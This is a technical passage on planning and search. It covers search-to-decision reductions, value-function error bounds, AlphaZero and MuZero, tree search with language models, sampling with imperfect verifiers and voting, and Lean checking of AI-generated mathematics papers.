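Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, removed the search. They trained one network to propose the next action from the current situation and the goal, and a predictor to forecast where that action would lead. Alternating between the two produces a five-step plan from a single forecast. Across four tasks and four distances to the goal, the method succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for LeWM with a cross-entropy search, and planned 1.9 to 16.5 times faster. The two systems also used different predictors, so the gain does not come only from removing the search.

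## Searching a tree of partial plans

The planners described so far score whole sequences of actions. A planner can search much more effectively on the same budget if it uses what it learns from the start of a plan to choose the rest.

If the six-digit lock displays how many leading digits of each guess are right, for example, the planner can find one digit at a time and needs at most 60 tries instead of up to a million. A twelve-digit lock with the same display would take at most 120 tries instead of up to a trillion.

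### Asking whether a partial plan can still succeed

A predictor could replace the display if it could predict whether a partial plan can still succeed. At each step, the planner would use it to check each of the b possible next actions, then take one predicted to leave success possible. A plan of H steps would then need at most b × H predictions instead of b^H trials. The courier with three choices at each of 20 junctions would need at most 60 predictions instead of trying 3.5 billion routes.

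Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns finding a solution into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the standard example, satisfiability, in which the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Given an oracle that answers whether any such setting exists, a program can find one in three steps:

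1. Ask whether any setting makes the formula true, and stop if the answer is no.
2. Set the first variable to true and ask again about the formula that remains. If the answer is no, set the variable to false instead.
3. Do the same for each of the other variables in turn.

With 40 variables, this takes 41 questions, even though the variables can be set in about a trillion ways. According to notes from the University of Maryland, finding a solution and deciding whether one exists are equally complex for many problems.

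The reduction moves the difficulty of search into the predictor, though, because the oracle has to answer a much harder question than an ordinary predictor does. An ordinary predictor works out the outcome of one plan, while the oracle may have to consider every way of completing a plan. With a simulator of an ordinary lock, for example, learning whether the code starts with 4 can require trying all 100,000 codes that do. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method can quickly answer the oracle's question in every case.

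This explains part of the disagreement over whether prediction or search is the hard part of planning. A planner with an exact predictor for complete plans may still need b^H trials, but almost no search is left if it can predict exactly what partial plans can still achieve.

### Value functions

In practice, planners use a value function, which estimates how well things will end if the planner acts well from a given situation onward. For the courier, the estimate could be the minutes to spare on the best route from a given junction. In a game, it is the expected result.

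Small errors in a value function can add up over a long plan. Suppose that outcomes score between 0 and 1, the predictor is exact, nothing is random, and the value function is never off by more than ε. The planner looks k steps ahead, carries out the sequence that ends in the situation with the highest estimated value, and repeats. By the 2ε bound, each of these choices lowers the best result still within reach by at most 2ε. The last choice loses nothing, because the planner can see the true outcome. Over H steps, the total loss is therefore at most:

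2ε × (H/k − 1)

Each choice requires looking at b^k sequences. With three actions per step, 40 steps and ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps looked ahead | Sequences examined in total | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1,944 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 236,196 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 7 billion | 0.02 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0 |

Looking five steps ahead removes most of the possible loss with little computation, but the computation needed grows quickly beyond that. At five steps, halving the value function's error would cut the largest possible loss to 0.07 with no extra search. Looking ten steps ahead instead would cut it to 0.06 but require searching about 120 times as many sequences. These are worst cases, but the table still shows why strong planners usually combine a value function with a search of moderate depth.

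### Why exact rules were not enough in Go

Every Go program has an exact predictor, because the rules determine the position after any sequence of moves and the winner at the end. Yet programs remained at amateur level for decades. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that NeuroGo and RLGO, which learned value functions by playing against themselves, reached a weak amateur level, and that programs using Monte Carlo tree search reached a strong one. The tree search programs estimated a position's value by playing fast simulated games from it to the end and counting the wins. They chose the moves in these games using rules that relied on human knowledge of Go.

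Chess programs had the same kind of exact predictor, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Chess has fewer legal moves per turn than Go, and its programs also had a good value function, which experts had written by hand with weights for the pieces and for features such as pawn structure and king safety. Nobody had managed to write one as good for Go.

AlphaGo reached champion strength with two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that estimated the chance of winning. It learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind 2017), learned only by playing against itself. Later that year, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The rules of Go were the same for all these programs, so none of the improvement came from better prediction of what a move does.

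### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each use a network that takes a position s and returns a probability p for each legal move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The network therefore serves as both a generator, through the probabilities, and a value function, through v.

Before each move, the program builds a tree of positions that could follow. For each move a from a position s in the tree, it stores three numbers:

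- P(s, a), the probability that the network gave the move;
- N(s, a), the number of times the search has taken the move;
- Q(s, a), the average value of the positions it reached by doing so.

The program then repeats the following steps, 1,600 times per move in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 times in AlphaZero's:

1. Selection: start at the current position and follow the tree until reaching a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At each step, take the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)).
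2. Expansion and evaluation: run the network once on the new position. Add its legal moves to the tree with their probabilities, and set their N and Q to zero.
3. Backup: go back along the path to the start. For each move on the path, add 1 to N and update Q to include the new value v. Reverse the sign of v for the opponent's moves, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

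The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 16 visits to the three moves available from a position:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but B has led to better positions, so the next visit goes to B. If that visit reaches a position worth −0.9, B's average falls to 0.1 and the following visit goes to A. C's U grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so C will eventually get another visit.

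When the search ends, the program chooses a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of times the search visited that move. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 1, a move with twice as many visits is twice as likely. As τ approaches 0, the program always plays the most visited move, as it does in matches.

During training, the program plays both sides of each game. For every position, it records π, the move probabilities from the search, and z, the eventual result. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce:

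(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. The third, with a small weight λ, keeps the parameters small to prevent overfitting. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Random noise in the probabilities at the root of each tree lets the program sometimes try moves that the network would otherwise rule out.

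*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches between AlphaZero and two champion programs. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo at shogi. It searched far more selectively than Stockfish, examining 80,000 chess positions a second compared with 70 million. It did not necessarily use less computing, because running a large network takes much more work than applying a handwritten formula.

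How AlphaZero combines values may also have helped. Stockfish uses minimax, which assumes each player will choose the move with the best value for them, so one badly overrated position can determine the value of a whole line of play. AlphaZero averages the values instead, and Silver and colleagues suggest errors then tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 positions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average will typically be off by 0.01, while the highest estimate will be about 0.25 too high. Real errors cancel less well, because a network tends to misjudge similar positions in similar ways.

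The method is general, but the value functions it produces don't transfer well between games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, so a builder has to train again for each new game.

### How much strength comes from search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search adds during play by entering AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with and without search. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

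| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone played its most probable move. It was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program and would beat it about once in 200,000 games, if the Elo formula held over so wide a gap. It was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. The gap understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves from search.

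The same project trained another network to predict the moves of human experts. On a set of professional games, it predicted 54% of moves correctly, compared with 49% for a network trained by self-play. The self-play program still beat the human-trained one after a day of training, so accuracy at predicting human moves was a poor guide to the quality of the moves a program chose.

Extra compute can go into training or into search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much one can replace the other by training about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute made it possible to cut search compute by a factor of about 15 without weakening play, until the search consisted of a single position.

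Whether to put more compute into training or search depends on how often the planner will run. Suppose training takes as much compute as searching for 1,000 moves. Ten times as much training takes extra compute equal to 9,000 moves of search, but it cuts the search needed for each later move by 14/15, so it reduces total compute after about 9,600 moves. Jones explains the tradeoff by noting that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise.

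Learning to play perfectly took about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's piece, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. The compute needed still grew exponentially, but far more slowly than the number of arrangements.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games. The result would be the same if each player drew a number of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won, which is generate-and-rank with a perfect scorer. Jones treats this similarity as a possible coincidence, since the evidence comes from only one type of game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that others found playing strength grew similarly with compute in Connect Four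 and Pentago.

### When search adds little

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, plans without being given the rules. It learns an abstract model and searches with it, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model predicts rewards, values and good moves, but does not have to predict what the screen will look like.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) removed search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. It scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full program got 100%.

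| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. In a separate test of fully trained programs, searching when choosing actions added only 7.4 percentage points. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, benefited strongly. The Go result is consistent with AlphaGo Zero's large gain.

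Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with an exact simulator and allowed up to 625 simulations per move. The median gain over the ordinary program was about two points. With the learned model, 625 simulations made the median score 4.7 points worse. Prediction errors were therefore a small part of what limited these programs' performance.

The network's move probabilities mattered much more. When Hamrick and colleagues used breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of its probability, performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. In the puzzle game Sokoban, trying all five actions and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the network's first choice. The likely reason is that the value function had learned mostly from sensible moves, so its estimates were unreliable for moves the program rarely made. Adding a wider search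 to a trained value function can cause the same problem.

Search also did little to make up for a lack of relevant training. In a simplified Pac-Man game with new kinds of maze, searching with the exact simulator raised scores somewhat, but they levelled off well below what training on those mazes would have achieved.

### How accurate a value function has to be

A* search explores partial plans in order of their cost so far plus a value function's estimate of the cost remaining. In *How Good Is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) proved that in several standard planning problems, A* must explore exponentially many situations even if the estimate is never off by more than a small constant.

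Such planners do badly on Gripper, a simple problem in which a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. The robot can take the balls in any order, so partway through a best plan, any set with an even number of balls may already be in the second room. With 20 balls, there are 2^19, or about 524,000, such sets. If the estimate is one step too low for every set, each one appears to lead to a plan shorter than the true best, and A* has to examine them all before it can rule out a shorter plan.

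A planner that did not have to prove its plan was the shortest could pick up any two balls and continue. The result is therefore a warning mainly for builders who need the best possible plan. *On the Value of Good Advice* (Dinh et al., 2007) proves related bounds for estimates that are accurate to within a small factor. In these bounds, the amount of search depends on how the quality of the possible solutions is distributed. This fits the Gripper example, where very many plans are equally good.

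Learning a value function can also take exponentially long. A common approach describes each situation and action by d numbers, called features, and estimates value as a weighted sum of them. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that finding a near-optimal plan of H steps can require a number of trials exponential in H, even when some choice of weights gets every value right to within an error of order √(H/d). For 20 steps and 2,000 features, this error is about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, up to a constant factor. The result holds even if nothing is random and the planner knows what every action does, as long as it does not know the rewards.

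Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that planning can be hard even when a weighted sum of the features gives the value of every action exactly. A planner that can query a simulator may still need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller total. Their example has random rewards at the last step. Earlier work had found an efficient method for worlds with no randomness.

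In both results, good weights exist but the planner doesn't have them. If it had the exact values, it could take the best action immediately. These are worst-case results, and self-play evidently finds useful value functions for Go and chess. But a builder can't assume that one will be as easy to find for a new task, even with an exact simulator and well-chosen features.

### Tree search with language models

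A language model can solve a problem by searching over sentences or steps of reasoning. The situation is the text so far, and each action adds a sentence or step to it, so this planner also has an exact predictor of each action's effect. It still needs a way to judge whether an unfinished solution will lead to a correct answer.

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) tried to do without separate judgements by using Levin tree search. This method divides the length of each partial solution by the probability that the model gives it, and always extends the one with the lowest result. It reaches any solution in the tree with g steps and probability π after at most g/π extensions, unless the search stops first. For a ten-step solution, the limit is about 29 extensions if each step has a probability of 90%, and 10,240 if each has a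 probability of 50%.

Finding the second one by drawing complete ten-step solutions at random would take 1,024 draws on average, which is also 10,240 steps. So in the worst case, a tree search guided only by the model's probabilities takes no fewer steps than sampling. In practice it can take fewer by not repeating the same steps.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared their Levin search with depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before trying another. If two opening steps have probabilities of 51% and 49%, depth-first search can use its whole budget on the first. Llama 3.1 8B solved 70.4% of a set of logic problems with Levin search and 49.0% with depth-first search. Accuracy rose with the budget, then levelled off because each search stopped at its first finished answer, right or wrong. With the same model, Levin search solved 33.3% of block-stacking problems that needed two steps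 but only 6.5% of those that needed twelve.

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) added a value function, a network trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. They then ran AlphaZero's search with Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. They tested this search and a modified version called ReSCALE on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

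| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero search | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero search | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With AlphaZero's search, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off and then fell as the budget grew to about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem. The fall on Game24 was only slightly larger than the typical variation between search settings, so it is weaker evidence. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the failures and found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few sentences and neglected the alternatives. Larger budgets worsened this imbalance, and the program then chose the most visited sentence.

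ReSCALE uses sequential halving to divide the budget more evenly at the start of each search. With eight candidate sentences and 24 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. It also adds random noise to the candidates' scores so that it does not always start with the same ones. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

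The change mostly prevented a decline. Going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the number of tokens on GSM8K but raised ReSCALE's accuracy by only half a point. Tree search was much more useful on Game24. Drawing 32 complete solutions and choosing the one the value network rated highest solved 54.1% of Game24 problems and 53.4% of GSM8K problems. Even the small tree search was about 20 points better than this on Game24, but less than three points better on GSM8K. This may be because a bad first step in Game24 can leave numbers that can no longer make 24, which a value network can learn to detect before the solution is finished.

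## Sampling many answers and picking one with a verifier

A planner can ask a language model for many complete answers and submit one of them, instead of searching a tree of partial solutions. This is generate-and-rank with whole answers as the candidates. A verifier replaces the predictor and scorer. It can be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a second language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers. Drawing more answers raises coverage, the chance that at least one of them is correct, but it doesn't correct the verifier's errors, which often determine how well the method works.

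### Two meanings of the generation–verification gap

Researchers use the phrase "generation–verification gap" for two different things. It can mean that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, trying one six-digit code on a lock takes seconds, but finding the right code takes half a million tries on average. It can also mean a shortfall in results, which Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define as coverage minus the share of tasks for which the system submits a right answer. If 90% of the pools contain a right answer but the system submits one on only 60% of tasks, the gap is 30 points, and all of it comes from selection failures.

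Sampling many answers and picking one with a verifier works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The verifier will then usually find the right answer if it is in the pool, so the success rate will be close to coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If coverage is far above the success rate, checking must be hard, at least for that verifier.

Checking an answer is not always easier for a language model than writing one. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) had CodeLlama-13B write database queries, then showed models pairs of queries, one right and one wrong. Guessing would pick the right query 50% of the time. CodeLlama-13B rated the right query higher in 58% of pairs on one test set and 49% on a harder one, while GPT-4-Turbo scored about 76% on both. CodeLlama-13B could therefore write some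 right queries that it could not tell from its wrong ones.

### How coverage grows

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N overstates coverage when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the gap on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved them 27% of the time on average. If it had solved every problem at that rate, ten samples would have given 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of samples, coverage reached 98%.

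The shape of the curve depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of missing is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

Taking ten times as many samples then cuts misses to about a tenth. If very hard tasks are more common, with a density proportional to 1/√p, misses shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, so cutting them to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

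Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. Splitting the samples between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B raised coverage on MATH by 1.6 points, compared with about five if the two had failed independently. Software agents also tend to fail on the same problems. Of the 500 real programming issues in the test set SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

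### Success with an imperfect verifier

Suppose the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the system submits a random one of the accepted answers, or nothing if there are none. Let t be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For a single sample:

- a = tp is the chance that the sample is right and the verifier accepts it;
- s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong.

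Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a right answer after N independent samples then follows in three steps:

1. The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N.
2. An accepted sample is right with probability a/s. The samples are independent, so this holds for whichever accepted sample the system picks.
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

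S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success rises toward a/s, the verifier's precision, but never exceeds it. The table applies the formula to a generator that is right 1% of the time and a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers.

| Samples | Coverage | Success if f = 2% | Success if f = 0.1% | Success if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
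| 10 | 10% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% | 59% | 61% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 32% | 91% | 99% |

Consider a case where 1% of sampled answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. For every 10,000 samples, it accepts 95 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so success levels off near 32% as the number of samples grows. With ten samples, the verifier's errors hardly matter, because the pool seldom contains a right answer.

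A weaker generator therefore needs a stricter verifier. With the same 2% false-acceptance rate and a generator that is right 30% of the time, the ceiling is 95%. If the generator is right once in a million samples, a 90% ceiling requires a false-acceptance rate of about one in ten million. Making up for a weak generator with a huge number of samples requires an almost perfect verifier.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analysed a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. It takes 1/s samples on average and has the same ceiling, which one can rewrite as:

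a/s = p + p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

The gain over a single unchecked answer is thus proportional to t − f, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing. A system may stop early only because its verifier accepts too many wrong answers. In the example above, the system with f = 2% stops after about 34 samples and is right 32% of the time. With f = 0.01%, it stops after about 104 samples and is right 99% of the time.

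Using a verifier can also make results worse. In Iyengar's data from a software agent, 32.5% of single attempts fixed the issue. Submitting only the attempts that a language-model verifier rated above 0.5 cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt to fall back on. The best policy was to skip the verifier with one attempt, use a low threshold with two, and use a higher threshold with four or more.

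Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. Their maximum accuracy is the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than a/s.

### When the right answer is outvoted

Majority voting submits the most common answer, so it needs no verifier. On MATH, it stalled near 43% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although coverage reached 98%. More votes can't close a gap like this. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A thousand samples will contain about 200 right answers and 300 copies of the wrong one, so the vote will almost certainly miss the right answer even though it is among the samples.

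*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) found a similar shortfall even when a trained verifier weighted the votes. The study drew 16 solutions to each of 441 hard geometry problems from a 7-billion-parameter model. A single solution had the right answer 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 had it on 68.9% of the problems, but weighted voting picked it on only 38.0%. Voting did particularly badly when the right answer appeared only once or twice among the 16. Then a wrong answer that appears five times wins unless the verifier gives the right one several times as much weight per vote.

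Coverage can be misleading because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. For 195 problems with a right answer in the pool, Yue and Qu took one solution that reached it and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given facts supported each step. GPT-5.4 judged every step supported in only 12 of these solutions. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. The pools may have held sounder solutions that weren't audited. Anyone who needs a valid derivation as well as a right answer would have to measure coverage of valid derivations separately.

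### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several judges, or one judge several times, reduces errors if the mistakes are independent. For example, a majority vote of three independent judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers will accept only 2.8% of them.

Real judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on 500 MATH problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges barely changed the success rate. It raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%.

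Extra calls lower the ceiling when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, the generator is right 40% of the time. The judges always accept 90% of the right answers and always reject the other 10%. Among the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough to be accepted on three calls out of four, and the other 40% are accepted on one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, for a ceiling of 56%. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all the plausible wrong answers and none of the others, so it accepts 60% of wrong answers and the ceiling falls to 50%.

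On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges disagreed more about wrong answers. Using nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised acceptance of right ones. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. A builder can tell which case applies by repeating the checks on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong.

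These measurements go out of date when the generator changes. The original unit tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models' wrong programs look and behave more like right ones. Stronger models are also right more often, so the ceiling doesn't necessarily fall, but an old estimate of f will be too low. Reward models with a fixed threshold had a similar problem, which disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. Pass-or-fail tests don't allow this adjustment.

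### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had more success by combining different verifiers and giving the better ones more weight. Their system, Weaver, uses 33 open reward models and judges. It converts each score into a yes-or-no vote, drops the least useful verifiers, estimates the accuracy of the rest, and uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is right.

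Weaver estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, so it needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose that three verifiers make independent errors and that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Write m₁₂ for how often verifiers 1 and 2 agree minus how often they disagree, and r₁ for the accuracy of verifier 1. Then m₁₂ = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1), and likewise for the other pairs, so:

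(2r₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then the m values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives (2r₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so verifier 1 is 90% accurate, provided it does better than chance. This calculation requires no labeled answers, but the estimates will be wrong if two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, averaging over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

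| Method | Right answers submitted |
|---|---|
| First answer only | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage, the most any method could get | 91.9% |

Weaver closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and full coverage. A plain average of the verifiers' scores barely beat submitting the first answer because it gave poor verifiers as much weight as good ones. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains because they tended to make the same errors on hard questions.

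Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained one small network, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for verification.

The gains may not carry over to other questions. When Iyengar submitted the answer with the highest Weaver score, 86% to 93% of answers to the MATH problems were right, compared with about 81% using judges. On GPQA, only about 43% were right, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single call to a random judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on a harder selection of GPQA questions, with a later version of Llama. Such a large difference is a good reason to try several verifiers on labelled examples before choosing one.

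### How accurate a verifier tree search needs

A builder with an imperfect verifier might hope that a cleverer search would make better use of it. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the generator, CodeLlama-13B, and changing the search and the verifier. They used 700 database questions and 500 school mathematics problems, and compared three methods:

- Re-ranking is generate-and-rank with complete programs.
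- Iterative correction asks the generator to revise the best program, for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one line or clause at a time. It judges each step by having the generator finish the program several times and taking the highest score.

The researchers controlled the verifier's accuracy by calculating each program's true score from the known answer and inverting it with a chosen probability. When the verifier was accurate 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both re-ranking and iterative correction. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the verifier was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two methods.

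Tree search probably needs a better verifier than re-ranking does, because verifier errors can mislead it at every step instead of only once. For example, if a bad step leads to five wrong programs and the verifier inverts 20% of scores, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five gets a high score and makes the step look good.

Tree search struggled on the harder database questions even with a perfect verifier of finished programs. In 12 of the 25 cases where iterative correction succeeded and tree search failed, tree search had chosen wrongly between partial programs with equal scores. This can easily happen before the search has found a correct program, when every step scores zero.

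Most of the real language models that Chen and colleagues tried as verifiers were less than 90% accurate. Showing them the results of running a program raised their accuracy by up to 30 points on database questions and 8 on mathematics, but tree search still brought negligible gains over re-ranking.

The 90% figure comes from one older model and a few kinds of task, so it is not a general threshold. In Ugadiarov and colleagues' later tests, tree search beat re-ranking by much more on Game24 than on school mathematics, so the advantage of tree search also depends on the task. Weaver's large gains came from combining a better verifier with plain re-ranking. Improving a verifier that is often wrong is a safer choice than building a tree search.

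### Nearly exact checking in mathematics

People and models can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so f is close to zero and the ceiling a/s is close to 1. The chance of success therefore depends almost entirely on whether the generator can produce a proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math papers that showed how good generators had become. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers contained solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in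 *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that most problems got only one prompt.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000, far too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. If failed attempts cost about the same, the total cost per problem with a result was roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

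A generator that wrote random symbols would never produce a proof of this kind, however fast Lean could check its attempts. This model made progress on about 9% of the problems, mostly from one prompt each. The generator therefore did nearly all the narrowing down of possible proofs, with very little done by an outer loop that samples answers and filters them. The figures don't show how much additional attempts would raise the 9%, since p may be close to zero on many of the remaining problems.

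A model can still search a lot with little outer search, because three hours of reasoning leaves room to try and abandon many approaches. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went through rounds of correction. One of the most important results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

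Lean seems to have served largely as a final check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of results for which finding all the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, and the model translated the arguments into Lean only afterwards. With the October release, OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so Lean can't have picked out the right answer for the results that still lacked Lean proofs.

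The papers without Lean proofs were less certain to be correct. OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

Lean checks only the statement someone has written in it, which may differ from the one in the paper. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is easy to catch, since Lean will reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous,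 because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone has to compare the two statements, which for a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups means checking about 5,600 lines of definitions.

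## When search picks out the predictor's mistakes

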